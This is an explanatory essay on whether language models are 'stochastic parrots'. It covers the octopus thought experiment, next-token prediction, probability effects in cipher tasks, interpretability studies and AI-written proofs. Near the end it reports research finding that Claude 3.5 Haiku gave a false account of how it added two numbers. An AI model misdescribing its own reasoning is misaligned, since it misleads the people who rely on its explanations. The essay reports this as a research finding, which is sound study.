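1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to convey.
2. A language model learns only from form, meaning the marks on the page.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out that relation.

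Bender and Koller concluded that a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it reads. To support the third premise, they imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, although it has never seen anything the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It copes with small talk, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks are. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

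Bender and Koller limited the argument to systems that learn only by predicting text. They accepted that a model might learn some meaning if its training data included photographs that go with the words. They also discussed a model that learns from Java programs without seeing what the programs do. Colleagues had pointed out that real collections of Java code include tests that state the right output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could learn meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize them.

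This concession could be large. Ordinary web pages are full of worked sums, questions with answers, and descriptions of what happened when someone ran a program. If a network can learn by itself to use these examples as Bender and Koller's learner would use the tests, then hardly any large collection of text consists of form alone, and the argument applies to almost no real model.

The popular version of "stochastic parrot" keeps the idea that language models stitch together forms they have observed, but it usually drops the argument about meaning and the question of who is accountable. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a Spanish introduction to language models, explains the phrase by saying that the models resemble a Markov chain and only repeat patterns from their training data. A simple Markov chain for text might choose each word by looking only at the last one or two. Bender, Gebru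 and colleagues did write about stitching, but they also noted that newer models take in far more context than older ones that looked at about five words.

### What "it predicts the next token" rules out

Imagine a weather forecaster whose reports are always two words long. She decides on the second word first. Half the time she expects snow, which in her town is always light. The other half she expects rain, and she calls it heavy 60 per cent of the time.

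A program can produce the same reports from left to right. The chance of a two-word text is the chance of its first word multiplied by the chance of the second word given the first. The forecaster starts 30 per cent of her reports with "heavy" and 70 per cent with "light". After "heavy" she always writes "rain". After "light" she writes "snow" about 71 per cent of the time (50 out of 70) and "rain" the other 29 per cent.

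| Report | Forecaster (second word, then first) | Program (first word, then second) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |
| Light rain | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.7 × 0.29 ≈ 0.20 |
| Light snow | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50 |

Nobody could tell from a pile of reports whether she or the program wrote them. The program's probabilities can also depend on the morning's temperature, as hers do.

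The same calculation works for texts of any length, with one multiplication for each additional word. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a next-token predictor can represent any probability distribution over sequences of tokens. A novelist's chapters, a calculator's answers and a parrot's phrases all have such a distribution. Saying that a system predicts the next token therefore rules out almost nothing about what it will write. It does rule out erasing an earlier word, though a model can still write "that was wrong" and try again.

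The result guarantees only that the right probabilities exist. Calculating them can be as hard as any problem someone can put into words. To predict the text after "The prime factors of 8,051 are", a model has to work out 83 and 97 or remember them, and "next-token prediction" describes either process.

### Training objective and mechanism

Developers choose what a model's training rewards, but this doesn't determine how the model earns the reward. Barez and colleagues say that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. For example, the small network that learned to add by going round a circle was rewarded only for right answers, not for using circles or cosines.

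In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the name "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of arguing that a system can't have an ability because we can describe what it does in simpler terms. Describing a piano as hammers hitting strings doesn't show that it can't produce harmony, and describing a brain as cells firing doesn't show that it can't think. The argument works only with separate evidence that nothing fitting the simpler description could have the ability. The forecaster's reports show how hard it would be to find such evidence for next-token prediction.

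Grzankowski and colleagues add that anyone who says "just" has to explain why they describe the model in terms of tokens and not something more basic. One could equally say that a model doesn't even predict words, because the computer only multiplies and adds numbers. They compare two systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so "just next-token prediction" can't explain why the first is bad at telling people how to whisk an egg.

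Exposing the fallacy doesn't show that a model understands anything. We know that pianos produce harmony, but people disagree about what language models can do. Millière and Buckner accept this, and suggest first assuming that a model only looks up stored answers, then seeing whether the evidence refutes that.

"Next-token prediction" has also become a less accurate description of training. In reinforcement learning, a model might attempt a mathematics problem many times while a program checks the answers. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. These tokens come from the model's own attempts rather than an existing text, and the successful steps may be ones that nobody has written before. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this as maximizing reward instead of only reducing prediction errors. The model still produces one token at a time, but it is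 no longer simply estimating how a document would continue.

Grzankowski and colleagues think that later training changes what a model is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started adding colours and selling it to children. WD-40, in their view, is still a water displacer even though people use it as a lubricant, because the company hasn't changed the formula to suit that use. They think chatbots are more like Play-Doh, since developers adjust them to answer questions well.

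### The best case for the phrase

A training objective can still be a good source of predictions, as McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" here means predicting each word from the ones before). They compared their approach to studying a bird by asking what it has to do to survive. Clark's nutcracker hides thousands of seeds a year, so we should expect it to remember places well, and it does better on tests of this than a related jay that relies less on hidden seeds. The nutcracker's need to find its seeds predicts its good memory but doesn't explain how its brain stores the locations.

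For language models, they predicted that accuracy would fall when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They reasoned from Bayes' rule, which implies that

P(output given input) is proportional to P(input given output) × P(output).

Suppose a model is decoding a message and has two candidate sentences. The letters favour the correct sentence by only 20 to 1, because the model is a little unsure of the cipher. But the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. Combining these odds favours the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. If the model read the letters well enough that they favoured the correct sentence by 10,000 to 1, it would get the answer right.

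They tested this on a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The likely sentences came from a news site. To make unlikely ones, they replaced some words with surprising words of the same length and then shuffled the order. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and 13 per cent of the unlikely ones. Its mistakes looked like the ones the theory predicts, such as turning "Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" into "Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

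They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same difficulty. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2.

Someone decoding the cipher letter by letter would do equally well on both kinds of sentence, so anyone who thought GPT-4 worked this way had no reason to expect such a gap. To predict it, McCoy and colleagues had to assume not only that the model predicts the next token, but also that it learned from internet text and that its estimates were imperfect. They claimed only that some versions of these tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do them. Their results therefore support taking next-token training seriously, but not the claim that models "just" predict the next token.

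Bachmann and Nagarajan found a different kind of failure, caused by the training itself. They gave models a map with several roads leading out of a central town and asked for the route to a named destination. During training, the model is given the correct route so far and predicts the next step. After the first step, it can succeed by following the only road onwards, so it learns little about choosing the right first road, which requires looking ahead. The models failed at this choice even on new maps of the kind they had trained on. Training them to predict several tokens at once fixed the problem in some settings.

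### Whether the effect persists

In 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated several of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. o1 did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was.

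The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly vanished. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. The difference returned on harder tests. When o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", it was more accurate in alphabetical order than in reverse.

More recent evidence comes from *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, in which Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted the letters. A random string gives no reason to prefer one shift to another, but each model favoured some shifts, and the favoured shifts differed between models.

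o1's results may not hold for the best models of late 2026, which are much more capable and can write and run a short program to decode a cipher. By the reasoning above, the effect should shrink as a model's confidence in the rule increases, and disappear when a program does the decoding. It is most likely to persist in hard tasks that a program can't easily do.

### Rhymes, invented languages and proofs

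*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes what happened inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

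Like the forecaster, the model had chosen a later word first and then produced the text from left to right. This doesn't conflict with its training, because the words in a line are easier to predict once its ending is set. The researchers found the features with a simplified copy of the model, which could have misled them, but they confirmed the effect by changing the features in the model itself. Planning a rhyme one line ahead is a short plan, so the result isn't evidence that the model can plan a whole essay.

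Another way to test the parrot claim is to set tasks where familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) did this by giving models descriptions of invented languages, with rules that are rare or unknown in real ones, and no examples to copy. A model that relied only on which words usually go together should have drifted back towards ordinary language. But each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Llama, which had no training beyond predicting text, also shifted in the right direction, but less strongly than the others.

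Mathematics provides the most striking evidence. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The next month, according to another of his posts, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. All three proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

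These proofs also count against a popular argument that Bachmann and Nagarajan discuss. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each token and can't recover from its errors, a text of 200 tokens will contain a mistake about 87 per cent of the time, and a text of 2,000 tokens almost always will. Since models now write long correct proofs, they must either make far fewer errors than this or find and fix the ones they make.

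| Version of the parrot claim | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model can only repeat or splice passages it has seen | False, since nobody had written these proofs before |
| A model uses only surface patterns, such as which words occur together | False for the models that followed the invented rules and planned the rhyme |
| A system that learns from form alone can't learn meaning | Hard to test on chatbots, whose training includes human ratings and often images |
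| A model never means anything by what it writes | Unsettled, and depends on what meaning something requires |

### The critics' replies

Bender has not withdrawn the criticism. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". A critic who takes this view can accept every proof of what a model is able to do and still answer that this doesn't settle whether the model understands what its words mean.

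Philosophers have long had examples to support this reply. Millière and Buckner describe "Blockhead", which Ned Block imagined in 1981. It converses exactly like an adult because a huge team of programmers has stored a good answer to everything anyone might say to it. Most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent, so behaviour alone can't be enough to show intelligence. But no one could have stored the proof of an unsolved problem in advance, and the rhyme experiment shows a model building its line around a word it has chosen. Blockhead shows that we need to look inside a system to judge whether it is intelligent, which is a reason to do more of this research.

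The proofs are also weaker evidence about meaning than they appear. Lean can check a formal proof by applying rules to symbols, without connecting them to anything outside the proof, so someone who has mastered only form should do best in mathematics. The octopus would fail with messages about coconuts and bears because it would have to know what the words refer to.

Present-day chatbots can give sensible advice about bears too. Bender and Koller could reply that these chatbots learned from more than form, an exception they had already stated in 2020. Another of their replies is harder to test. They considered programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no paired translations. If these ever matched ordinary translation programs, they suggested, this might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A critic could say the same about each new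 ability, much as vitalists narrowed their claims after each new synthesis, and "understanding" would then make less and less difference to what a system can do.

The original worry about accountability doesn't depend on whether the program has a detailed model of the world. A mistranslation can send someone to prison either way, and it is still reasonable to ask who is responsible.

### "It really understands" and "it reasons"

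People who reject these slogans often have slogans of their own. Both sides correctly accept that a language model predicts the next token, so they disagree only about the word "just" in "It just predicts the next token". "Really" has the same role in "It really understands". Someone who says this can count every right answer as understanding and every wrong one as a momentary misunderstanding, and then no result could surprise them.

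The claim becomes testable when the speaker names a task and a standard. Someone who understands a shift cipher should be able to move letters by 12 places as easily as by 13, and should decode a strange sentence as accurately as an ordinary one. Although GPT-4 decoded many messages correctly, it didn't fully understand the cipher by this standard; o1 came closer. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues distinguish what understanding is from how we could tell whether a model has it. They find no decisive reason to think that models could never understand language, or that they certainly will.

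*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model that works through a problem in steps is doing a kind of reasoning, even if it doesn't fully understand the concepts involved. On this view, such models are no longer mere parrots, and "it reasons" is partly a description that anyone can check by stopping the model from writing out its steps and seeing whether it does worse.

People may also take "it reasons" to mean that a model used the steps it describes. The Anthropic researchers found a case where it hadn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one that estimated the total and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This account was clear and had parts that one could reason about, but it was false as a description of how the model had got the answer.

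Slogans on either side can lead people to stop asking questions too early. The next tokens a model predicts might be a command that deletes a company's files, and the files would be gone however the model produced the command. But as Grzankowski and colleagues note, it would be hard to see how AI systems could be dangerous if everyone thought of them as just next-token predictors. On the other hand, someone who hears that a model "really understands medicine" may not think to check how it does on rare diseases, where the right answer is unlikely.
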